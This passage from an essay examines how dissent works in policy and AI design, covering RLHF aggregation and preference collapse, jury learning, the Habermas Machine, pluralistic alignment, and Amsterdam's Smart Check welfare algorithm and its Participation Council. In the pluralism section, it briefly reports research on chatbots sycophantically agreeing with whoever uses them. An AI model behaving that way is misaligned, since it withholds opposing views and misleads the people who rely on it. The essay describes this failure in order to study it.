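None of this shows that dissent improves value judgments. The officials' problem has a right answer only because the example treats every merit as equally important. If one official cares most about price and another about claimants' privacy, they can share everything they know and still disagree, like the neighbours who put different values on catching a fraud. Nemeth's experiments come closer to showing that dissent helps, because she looked at how people thought rather than whether they found a correct answer, but having more ideas about what matters does not always mean having better ones.

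Dissent could still help indirectly. Most value judgments depend on beliefs about how a policy affects people, and an objector can get others to reveal what they know about those effects. If the men in the forestry groups had argued about the ban on collecting firewood, one of them might have mentioned his wife's five-hour trips. The group's response would then have depended on how much her time mattered to them.

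### When dissent does harm

Some objections make inquiry worse. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that climate scientists have lost time to an endless stream of poor objections, and that personal attacks have made some of them reluctant to state their findings plainly. Biddle and Leuschner suggest that dissent from a scientific claim is harmful when four conditions hold together:

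- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenters' research breaks the accepted standards of the field.
- The dissenters are much more worried about costs to producers than about risks to the public.
- Those costs and those risks fall largely on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent, and that trying to suppress it may also silence useful critics. They would put more effort into earning the public's trust. Their argument is a strong objection to banning or ignoring dissenters, but a weaker one to a journal rejecting bad research, whichever side that research supports.

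The four conditions also fit factual disputes much better than value challenges. A claimant who says that nobody should investigate so many innocent people has not violated any research standard. Repeating her objection may take up an official's time, but she and others like her bear most of the risk if the office is wrong. If the office dismissed her objection as harmful dissent, it would be using that concept against the sort of people it was meant to protect.

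In one of the forums that Niemeyer's team studied, the most committed climate sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were present, and left once they realised they would not get their way. The group's score on the index then improved. Their departure may have helped because they had only been obstructing the others, or the remaining members may have found it easier to reason alike without their most stubborn critics. The score does not distinguish between these explanations.

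Disagreement can also discourage participation, whatever people's motives. In *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong cite work by the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that people who encounter a range of political views tend to take less part in politics. The most active citizens mostly talk to people who agree with them. A channel that exposes everyone to constant argument may therefore lose some of the people whose input is most needed.

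### When people mistake what a dissenter objects to

Officials can also welcome dissent but misunderstand it, which King and colleagues call misidentified dissent. They distinguish disputes about facts, clashes between people who want different things, and clashes between worldviews, in which the two sides do not accept the same kinds of evidence. Some disagreements fit none of these categories. People may accept the same evidence and argue sincerely but differ over how to interpret a principle or how much weight to give it. Discussion might resolve such a disagreement, but people will not try it if they have already decided that they face a clash of worldviews.

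This mistake is easy to make because policy debates divide people into supporters and opponents. Someone may share a policy's aim but reject the policy, which King and colleagues call attenuated dissent. Their example from climate politics is Bjørn Lomborg, who accepts that humans are warming the planet but opposes rapid cuts in emissions because he would rather spend the money on human development. Anyone who answers him with more temperature records has misunderstood his objection.

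In 2011 Quebec's National Assembly unanimously passed a motion to keep the kirpan, a ceremonial dagger that Sikhs wear, out of its building. The official reason was security. According to King and colleagues, Sikhs argued that the kirpan was a religious symbol and not a weapon, and none argued that religion should override security. The two sides might have discussed this narrower disagreement, but Quebec's politicians presented the case as a test of the province's secularism.

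The same article is less convincing when it treats the French dispute over Muslim headscarves in schools as another small difference that people turned into a deep conflict. Some of those who wanted a ban saw the headscarf as a sign of women's subordination, so for them the difference was not small. People can misidentify dissent by making a disagreement look shallower than it is, and an official who tells a claimant that they both really want the same thing may be doing this.

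A procedure can distort an objection even if everyone involved listens carefully. The Kluane First Nation, an Indigenous people in the Yukon, has negotiated with the Canadian government over land. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, whose work King and colleagues discuss, explains that a land claim has to use the language of property, which does not match the Kluane people's traditional relationship with the land. To make a claim, they had to speak as if they accepted the idea of property, even though it threatened the way of life they were trying to protect.

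King and colleagues think the practical question was who should govern which areas, and that both sides could have discussed this without first agreeing on what property is. The invented office could create a similar problem with a form that asks claimants which item in their file is wrong. Someone who objects to the use of irregular wages would have to leave the form blank or make up an error, and the office would then record her as having no complaint or a false one.

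## Can a model represent the people who disagree?

An office whose forms fail to record some objections might try to predict them instead. Developers already train models to reproduce people's judgments, and some recent systems predict how particular people would disagree. If the predictions were good enough, the benefit office could consider a seasonal worker's objection without meeting her. Whether this could replace hearing from her depends on how much of her disagreement a model can capture, and on what she could do with that disagreement that a model can't.

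### One score for everyone

Developers usually train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single score that fits the raters' choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A to a question and 30 per cent prefer answer B. In the usual formula, the odds that a rater prefers A are e^*d*, where *d* is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, so *d* is about 0.85. The reward model records the disagreement only as this difference, which doesn't identify the 30 per cent and would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked A seven times in ten.

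If training simply maximises the score, the chatbot will give answer A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51 per cent majority would have the same effect. In practice, developers penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, training multiplies the original odds of answer A by 2.33 to the power of 1/β.

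| Share of A before training | Share of A after, β = 1 | Share of A after, β = 0.1 | Share of A after, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% | 100% |

The chatbot matches the raters in only one of these nine cases. In most of the others, answer B almost disappears, although the reward model recorded the split perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They cite Santurkar and others, who found that language models often assigned more than 99 per cent probability to the dominant opinion. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with one that encourages varied answers, which in theory restores the 70 to 30 split. A version of it tested on two small models reduced a measure of the mismatch by 29 and 41 per cent.

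But matching the split is not obviously better for the minority. If users are divided as the raters were, a chatbot that always gives answer A pleases 70 per cent of them, while one that gives A and B at random in a 70:30 ratio pleases only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). To give B to the people who want it, the chatbot would need information about who they are, and pooling the ratings removes that information.

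*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an invented example of what a minority can lose. A chatbot advises American school students on applying to college, and most of the students who compare its answers come from well-off families. The well-off students prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need. Like the town's vote on night deliveries, the comparisons don't record how much the choice mattered to each person.

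Pooling doesn't always favour the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often, on average, raters prefer it to each of the others. Suppose developers add answers C and D to the comparisons. The 70 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, D and the 30 per cent rank them B, C, D, A. A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with each other answer, but B wins 30 per cent against A and every comparison with C and D, an average of about 77 per cent. B now gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The majority could put A back in first place by pretending to like B least, so raters have a reason to misreport their preferences.

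The theorem assumes unlimited data, and real reward models may capture less about disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared the scores that reward models gave to pairs of answers. The gaps between scores were similar whether raters had agreed or disagreed, even when the training data included every rater's label. The scores would therefore give a developer little sign that a question was divisive.

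One response is to learn each user's preferences separately instead of pooling them, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues. That makes sense for a chatbot's tone, since one user can have blunt answers and another cautious ones. But the benefit office can't give each claimant her own fraud threshold, so someone still has to choose how to combine people's views.

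### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer make that choice openly. They worked on software that detects toxic comments online, using 107,620 comments that five people each had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Two raters of the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic at all 36 per cent of the time. A standard classifier learns a single answer from such data, usually the majority's. Jury learning instead takes four steps:

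1. Train a model to predict how each rater would judge a comment that nobody has rated. It combines a language model with the methods of film recommendation, which infer one viewer's taste partly from the tastes of similar viewers.
2. Choose the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, with seats divided evenly among four racial groups.
3. Draw 100 juries at random from the raters who fit that description.
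4. Average the predicted ratings within each jury, and take the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. A verdict of 1 or more means that the comment is toxic.

The system also shows how each simulated juror voted, and it can find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict. Someone whose post the site removed could then learn that it would have stayed up if two of the jurors had been different.

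The jury learning model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and a developer who knows only a person's race, sex and politics will often misjudge that person's opinions. The standard classifier's error was also much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the jury learning model's errors were similar for the two groups (0.65 and 0.62).

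Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform, to see what difference the juries would make. Twelve of the moderators were white and all were under 35. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share in the original data. On average, the juries changed 13.6 per cent of the classifications, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual. This shows that the choice of jury affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better.

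The person who builds or runs the classifier picks the jury. In an American court, both sides can challenge prospective jurors, but here a developer could leave out an inconvenient group without telling anyone. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and note that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that people can object to it. Choosing who gets seats is a value commitment, like the office's threshold, and jury learning at least makes that choice visible enough to contest.

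Jury learning is a form of aggregation. The simulated jurors don't exchange reasons or persuade one another, and Gordon and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce that part of a jury's work. Later research has mainly improved the predictions, but better predictions don't help a developer decide who should be on the jury. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning on every data set tested, including for raters absent from its training data.

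### The Habermas Machine

A team at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system that predicts people's preferences but also lets them reply. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain. The participants mostly met online in groups of five to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

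Each member first writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model uses each member's opinion to predict how she would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner by a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. It repeats this to produce several statements, which the members then rank themselves. They write private critiques of the statement they ranked highest, and the system uses these to draft revised statements. After ranking the revisions, the members choose between the top original statement and the top revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

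To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, and their groups had no chance to criticise a first draft. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

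Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar degree when members preferred the human mediator's statement, so having a good joint statement may matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote it.

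Minorities gained influence over the wording of group statements, but opinions moved more often towards the majority. Where members disagreed at the start, the minority averaged 29 per cent of the group. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, and estimated how strongly the minority's opinions influenced the group's statement. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques. The majority grew in about 30 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The weight reflects only how far a statement leans to each side, so a statement could move towards the minority's position and still omit the minority's main reason.

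Several critics object to the system's aim rather than its accuracy. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around consensus, so a program that maximises endorsement may work against the free communication he valued. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion, which are hard to form when members never speak to one another.

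Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary of their dispute. This answers Volpe only in part, because the system selects statements by predicted approval, and a vague statement may win more approval than one that describes a disagreement precisely. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, acknowledges that the method might produce short, bland statements in large groups.

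They also point out that any members whose rankings the model predicts less accurately have in effect received a faulty ballot in the simulated election. This could happen to people who write in non-standard English, or who differ from the people whose data trained the model. The researchers suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking them questions when the model is uncertain. They warn that members could learn to misstate their opinions to influence the result.

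One proposal would seat a thousand people at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. This would let participants check every stage, but it could lose objections held by a scattered minority. If 100 people share an objection and each sits at a different table, every table might drop it as one person's view, even though the same people would fill ten tables if seated together. To avoid losing such objections, an organiser could pass on the dissents from each table along with its statement.

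*Habermolt* (2026) argues that mediators such as the Habermas Machine are still limited by people's attention, because participants have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, even when it is online. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save participants time, but it would also remove the stage at which a member of the group reads a statement and says what is wrong with it.

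### Pluralism and the views that models miss

Since 2024 researchers have increasingly studied these problems under the name pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to reflect people's differing values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims, which a single system may combine. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the office's fraud threshold:

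- Under Overton pluralism, it describes the range of positions that people hold and can defend.
- Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from a perspective the user names, such as that of a seasonal worker.
- Under distributional pluralism, its answers to repeated questions match the proportions in a population, so if 60 per cent of citizens favour the strict threshold, about 60 per cent of its answers do too.

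A model can achieve one aim and fail at another. For example, a chatbot might reproduce the 60 to 40 split exactly but caricature the seasonal worker's reasons. Varied answers alone also don't show that a system covers the views people actually hold, since they may only reflect the model's uncertainty.

Recent work reports three ways in which models fail to represent people who disagree. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which proposes a test of whether models can represent several perspectives, reviews studies in which training on human feedback narrowed the range of answers and favoured majority or culturally dominant views. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often respond inconsistently or in stereotypes. A 2026 paper arguing for personalised models cites studies by Fleisig and Jiang in which models predicted the majority's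 ratings well but systematically mispredicted those of minority raters.

That last finding seems to conflict with jury learning's nearly equal errors for Black and Asian raters. But Gordon's model had earlier ratings from many of the individuals it was predicting, including more than 1,700 Black raters in the test data alone. Poor prediction of minorities is therefore not inevitable, but it is most likely where developers have little information from the people concerned, which is also where they would most like to rely on prediction.

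*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a chatbot trained to represent many views may still simply agree with whoever is using it. In that case, an official who says that the strict threshold is obviously right would not hear the opposing view, even though the model could have described it. The paper proposes that the chatbot point out the conflict of values, and change its answer in response to good reasons rather than insistence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that personalised models could become echo chambers, calls the modelling of perspectives an open problem, and notes that someone still has to decide which views count as acceptable.

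### Predicted and expressed dissent

Better data may correct many of these failures. A more basic objection is that, even if a model predicted everyone's opinions accurately, its predictions could not replace people raising new considerations, withdrawing consent or holding someone to account.

A language model can produce an argument that nobody in a meeting has made, such as that fraud investigations could lead landlords to evict innocent claimants. But it can't show whether this is happening in the town or how much it matters to the tenants. A claimant who has just lost her flat can report both. Her experience may also change her opinion in a way that couldn't be predicted from her earlier answers, as the first citizen changed her valuation of catching fraud after her brother's investigation. A model trained before the program began has no data on what people learned from living with it.

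Consent is a clearer case. A surgeon may be 95 per cent sure that a patient would agree to an operation, but if the patient is awake the surgeon still has to ask, because even an accurate prediction of her agreement does not give permission. She can also change her mind at the last moment. Someone who rated 20 comments for Gordon's data set might appear on thousands of simulated juries without hearing about any of them, so she would have no chance to say that her opinions had changed or that she wanted to leave.

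The claimant, unlike a simulation of her, can also press an official for an answer. She can reject a poor explanation, appeal, contact a newspaper or vote against the government. The office can ignore the simulation without consequence, or replace it with one that produces fewer objections. Gordon and colleagues recognise that a platform might use simulated juries to avoid blame for its decisions, and insist that the organisation remains responsible. But someone outside the organisation has to be able to enforce that responsibility.

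How much these differences matter depends on why dissent is valuable. Someone who sees deliberation as a way to learn about values may regard an accurate prediction of what dissenters would say as useful evidence, much like a good survey. Habermas thought a norm's validity depends partly on people assessing one another's reasons in a real discussion, which a prediction leaves out. Urbinati would object even if the simulated claimants always reached the right decision, because the real claimants would have lost their share of political power.

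### People who would never attend

The first argument for predicting objections is that meetings miss many of the people affected. Suppose the benefit office invites all 10,000 claimants to a hearing and 40 come. The rest may work nights, look after children or fear drawing attention to themselves. Tessler and colleagues argue that comparisons of online and face-to-face deliberation should count the harm to people who can take part in neither. For many claimants, the realistic alternative to a predicted objection is no objection. Surgeons already make a similar prediction when they rely on what an unconscious patient would probably want.

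This is a good reason to use predictions, but it doesn't justify treating them as votes. The office often knows least about the claimants who stay away from hearings, so the model has to infer their opinions from those of people who have similar records. Brennan's enlightened preference voting had the same weakness. And unlike the unconscious patient, most absent claimants could answer if the office telephoned at a suitable time.

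The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If the model wrongly predicts that night workers will object to a new rule, the office wastes some time asking them. If it wrongly predicts that they will be content, and the office doesn't ask them as a result, the error may go unnoticed. It is therefore safer to consult people because the model predicts they will object than to skip consulting them because it predicts they will agree.

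The office could check the model by contacting a random sample of the people it expects to be content. If it called 200 of them and 30 objected, it would know that the predictions were wrong for about 15 per cent of that group. It could then ask the 30 for their reasons and look for what they had in common. If most of them had irregular wages, the model would be missing objections from some of the people the office had hoped to include by using it.

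## Contesting a system's purpose before it is deployed

Telephoning claimants is useful only if the office can still act on what they say, and it can change the most before it has a working system. It can then decide whether to build the system at all, what the system should predict, which data it may use and what would count as success. The office in this hypothetical example could predict honest mistakes instead of fraud, exclude data on irregular wages, or agree to scrap the system if too many innocent people lose their homes.

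These early choices limit what later challenges can achieve. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI for *Two Means to an End Goal*, using a French program for detecting welfare fraud as their example. The experts thought explanations and appeals do little good if the policy behind a system is based on the wrong values.

### What Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to

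In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. Caseworkers were already making that choice. More than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since people who are overpaid may have to return the money.

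The city already had a body that could speak for claimants. Gemeente Amsterdam's ordinance, the *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), set up a Participation Council of up to 15 members, with at least a third of the seats for benefit recipients and the rest for organisations that represented them. The council could advise on any welfare policy, whether or not officials had asked, and the city's executive had to weigh its advice expressly. The council could not take up individual cases or stop a project. The city also had to ensure that recipients who joined did not suffer for it in their dealings with the benefits department, which is a useful protection for people who fear that complaining will get them investigated.

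Staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after work on it began. They explained the data it would use and their tests for bias, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, gives three objections:

- Treating age and some other characteristics as signs of risk was discriminatory.
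- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city could meet the first objection by changing the program's inputs. The second was a value challenge to the whole project. The council put fraud at around 3 per cent of applications. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications the city later ran through the program would have been fraudulent, and the city would have processed the data of more than 1,500 honest people to find them. Whether that is too many is a question of values, like the question about *v*, the value of finding one more fraud. The third objection was about who should decide, so no improvement to the program could answer it.

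The city removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, reduced the number of inputs and handled personal data more carefully. It then went ahead, and the council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the whole council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". Dewey might have replied that fear among people who have lived through such investigations is evidence about those investigations. But de Koning was probably right that no version would have satisfied the council, because its members had rejected the system's purpose and the city was offering to discuss its design.

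### Choosing a measure of fairness

In May 2022 the team tested its first model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Officials had to choose a measure of fairness to judge the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much the judgment depended on this choice.

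| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those the model flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first measure and Dutch applicants worse on the second. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That reason is defensible, and it is a value commitment, just like the invented office's threshold. The Participation Council had withdrawn before these results arrived, so it had no part in deciding what to do about them.

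The engineers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag parents than people without children, and that gap grew.

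### What the pilot found

In 2023, the city ran a pilot on real applications to find out whether the program treated groups equally and whether it was better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, dates the pilot from April to July, while openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

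Accounts of the program's accuracy conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the program appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem. The joint investigation describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the program, but Lighthouse's own methodology describes the program replacing the caseworkers' screening. If the program did replace it, the city had no caseworkers' results from the same months to compare with the program's. Lighthouse gives the more detailed account, though it relied on totals that the city calculated. It blames the extra investigations mostly on a cut-off score that was too low, which the city could easily have raised.

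The bias was harder to fix. In the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, the reverse of the first model's pattern. In its evaluation, the city called its bias analysis inconclusive. A gap of this size can be hard to interpret in a short trial. If a program wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, the difference could well be due to chance. The pilot gave the city reason to worry about discrimination but did not establish how much there was.

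### Why Smart Check ended

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs on the city's executive, stopped the project, although the team had wanted another 12 months to improve the program. He said he did so because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024.

The Participation Council's objections changed the program's inputs, but the pilot supplied the stated reason for ending the project. After receiving the advice to stop, the city continued for 20 months and tested the program on real applicants. Still, openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the program's development and notes that the elected councillors shared many of the Participation Council's concerns.

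If the pilot had found no bias and the program had clearly outperformed the caseworkers, Groot Wassink would have lost his reason for stopping, and the city would probably have carried on. The Participation Council's objections about proportionality and democratic control would have been just as strong. The members had predicted that the system might discriminate, and the results made that worry more credible, but nobody with the power to stop Smart Check did so on the grounds that its purpose was wrong.

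The objections may still have had an indirect effect. Groot Wassink later told councillors that if the pilot had revealed an enormous bias, some parties "would have rightly criticized me". Earlier that November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that the project carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was necessary. People also remembered the childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud and the government resigned in 2021. Any of these could have made Groot Wassink less willing to allow another year of testing, but the published accounts don't show how much each mattered.

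Stopping the program did not remove the bias, because Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. When the city tested them, the caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that the old process was discriminatory too and that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Objections like these were too broad for a consultation about one program whose purpose the city had already chosen.

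In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a smaller replacement. The new council can advise on individual projects, but the executive still has to consider its advice, not follow it. Former members of the old council cannot join, which gives other people a turn but excludes everyone who examined Smart Check for the old council.

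### Consultation duties in impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out a system's purpose and risks, usually before using it. Smart Check went through several, including one on data protection and one on human rights. They made the project more careful, but the organisation that wants the system usually still decides whether to use it. The main European routes for contesting a system differ in how much they offer an objector.

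| Route | Who may speak | Who must answer | Can an objection stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council, until 2024 | Recipients and their organisations | The executive had to weigh the advice | No |
| Data protection impact assessment (EU data protection law) | People whose data the system uses, "where appropriate" | Nobody has to answer them | No, but a regulator can prohibit the data processing |
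| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act) | Anyone the organisation chooses to invite | Nobody has to answer them | No |
| Lawsuit | People and groups with legal standing | The defendant, and then the judge | Yes, if the system is unlawful |

The fundamental rights assessment is the newest of these. Article 27 of the AI Act requires it from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from banks and insurers for certain uses of high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and how they will handle complaints. They must also notify a regulator of the results. A recital suggests that they could involve representatives of the affected groups, but the article does not require it. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that organisations involve such representatives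 as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out.

The assessment is also not required yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed the rules for systems of this kind until December 2027, the National Law Review reported that month.

People can't object to an assessment they can't read. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, filed public records requests with ten municipalities to get their algorithm impact assessments published. Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check and gave Lighthouse the system's code, but its record on participation more generally was weaker. *Rekenkamer kritisch* (Wagemakers and Hielkema, 2022) reported the city audit office's finding that officials rarely explained why they had not involved residents and often consulted organisations instead.

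Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) later adopted a participation ordinance that encourages officials to choose explicitly how much influence residents will have. The rule is modest but sensible, because if officials had told the Participation Council at the first meeting that it could change Smart Check's inputs but not stop the project, its members could have decided whether to spend six months on it or take their case to elected councillors straight away.

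A court has more power than an adviser. The Dutch government introduced SyRI, an earlier system for detecting welfare fraud, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*). Civil rights organisations then sued, and a court halted the system for violating the European Convention on Human Rights. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes the case in its study of abandoned algorithms. But a court can only rule on whether a system is lawful, so citizens who think a lawful fraud detector is a bad use of public money need a political way to contest it.

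### Public input into the rules of language models

Companies that build chatbots write down how the models should behave, and a few have asked the public to help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements supported across the main opinion groups and turned them into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

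About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's constitution did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in tests. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants could not require Anthropic to adopt the others, and in January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution written mainly by its own staff.

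People voted without replying to one another, so the method was aggregation. It also removed the hardest questions. The researchers left out a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because the opinion groups disagreed about them. A list of what nearly everyone accepts is useful, but it doesn't guide the model when the common good conflicts with individual rights or liberty.

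Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to make progress on such conflicts in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). With funding from OpenAI, they recruited 500 Americans and asked how a chatbot should respond in difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to and summarised the answers as a value. Participants then read stories about someone who had moved from acting on one value to acting on another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which arrows point from values to those that participants considered wiser.

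Suppose one participant wants the chatbot to remind the girl of her church's teaching, and another wants it to help her work out what her faith asks of her. If most people who compare the two think that moving from the first to the second is a gain in wisdom, the second ranks higher for that situation, even if fewer people proposed it. Klingefjord and his co-authors report that 89 per cent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even when it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

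This method comes closer than a vote to finding out what people have learned about values. It resembles Dewey's account, in which someone revises a value after living by it, but the participants judged a short story written by a language model. They may have responded to how persuasive the story was, or to a culture they all shared. The study produced a graph but did not use it to train a deployed chatbot.

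OpenAI reported its own exercise, *Collective Alignment*, in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to questions on contested subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly matched. Where they differed, staff drafted changes and adopted some of them, mainly to make existing rules clearer. OpenAI declined to allow political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass persuasion. It also put off allowing erotica for adults, which it said it supported in principle but needed to research further.

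OpenAI reported what it had declined and why, which is more of an answer than most consultations give participants. It still decided alone which objections to accept, and participants could not appeal. All three exercises were also about how a chatbot should answer, so nobody could use them to object to building or releasing a more capable one.

### Participation as decoration

Mona Sloane and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use participation to make a system look legitimate while keeping control of it. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. People who do the work often receive little credit or pay, and those who are consulted may have no influence over the result. Murray-Rust,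 Alfrink and Zaga describe a similar lack of influence in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), where they write that city governments' public engagement mostly stops at education and raising awareness. They want people to be able to influence decisions to commission and deploy a system, as well as its outputs.

Amsterdam's consultation changed the program. But the city later presented participation as a success of the project, even though the participants had asked the city to stop. Sloane worries about this sort of use. A defender of consultation can answer that even a weak one leaves evidence. Reporters could quote the Participation Council's letter three years later, and a resident who wants to oppose the next such program can cite it.

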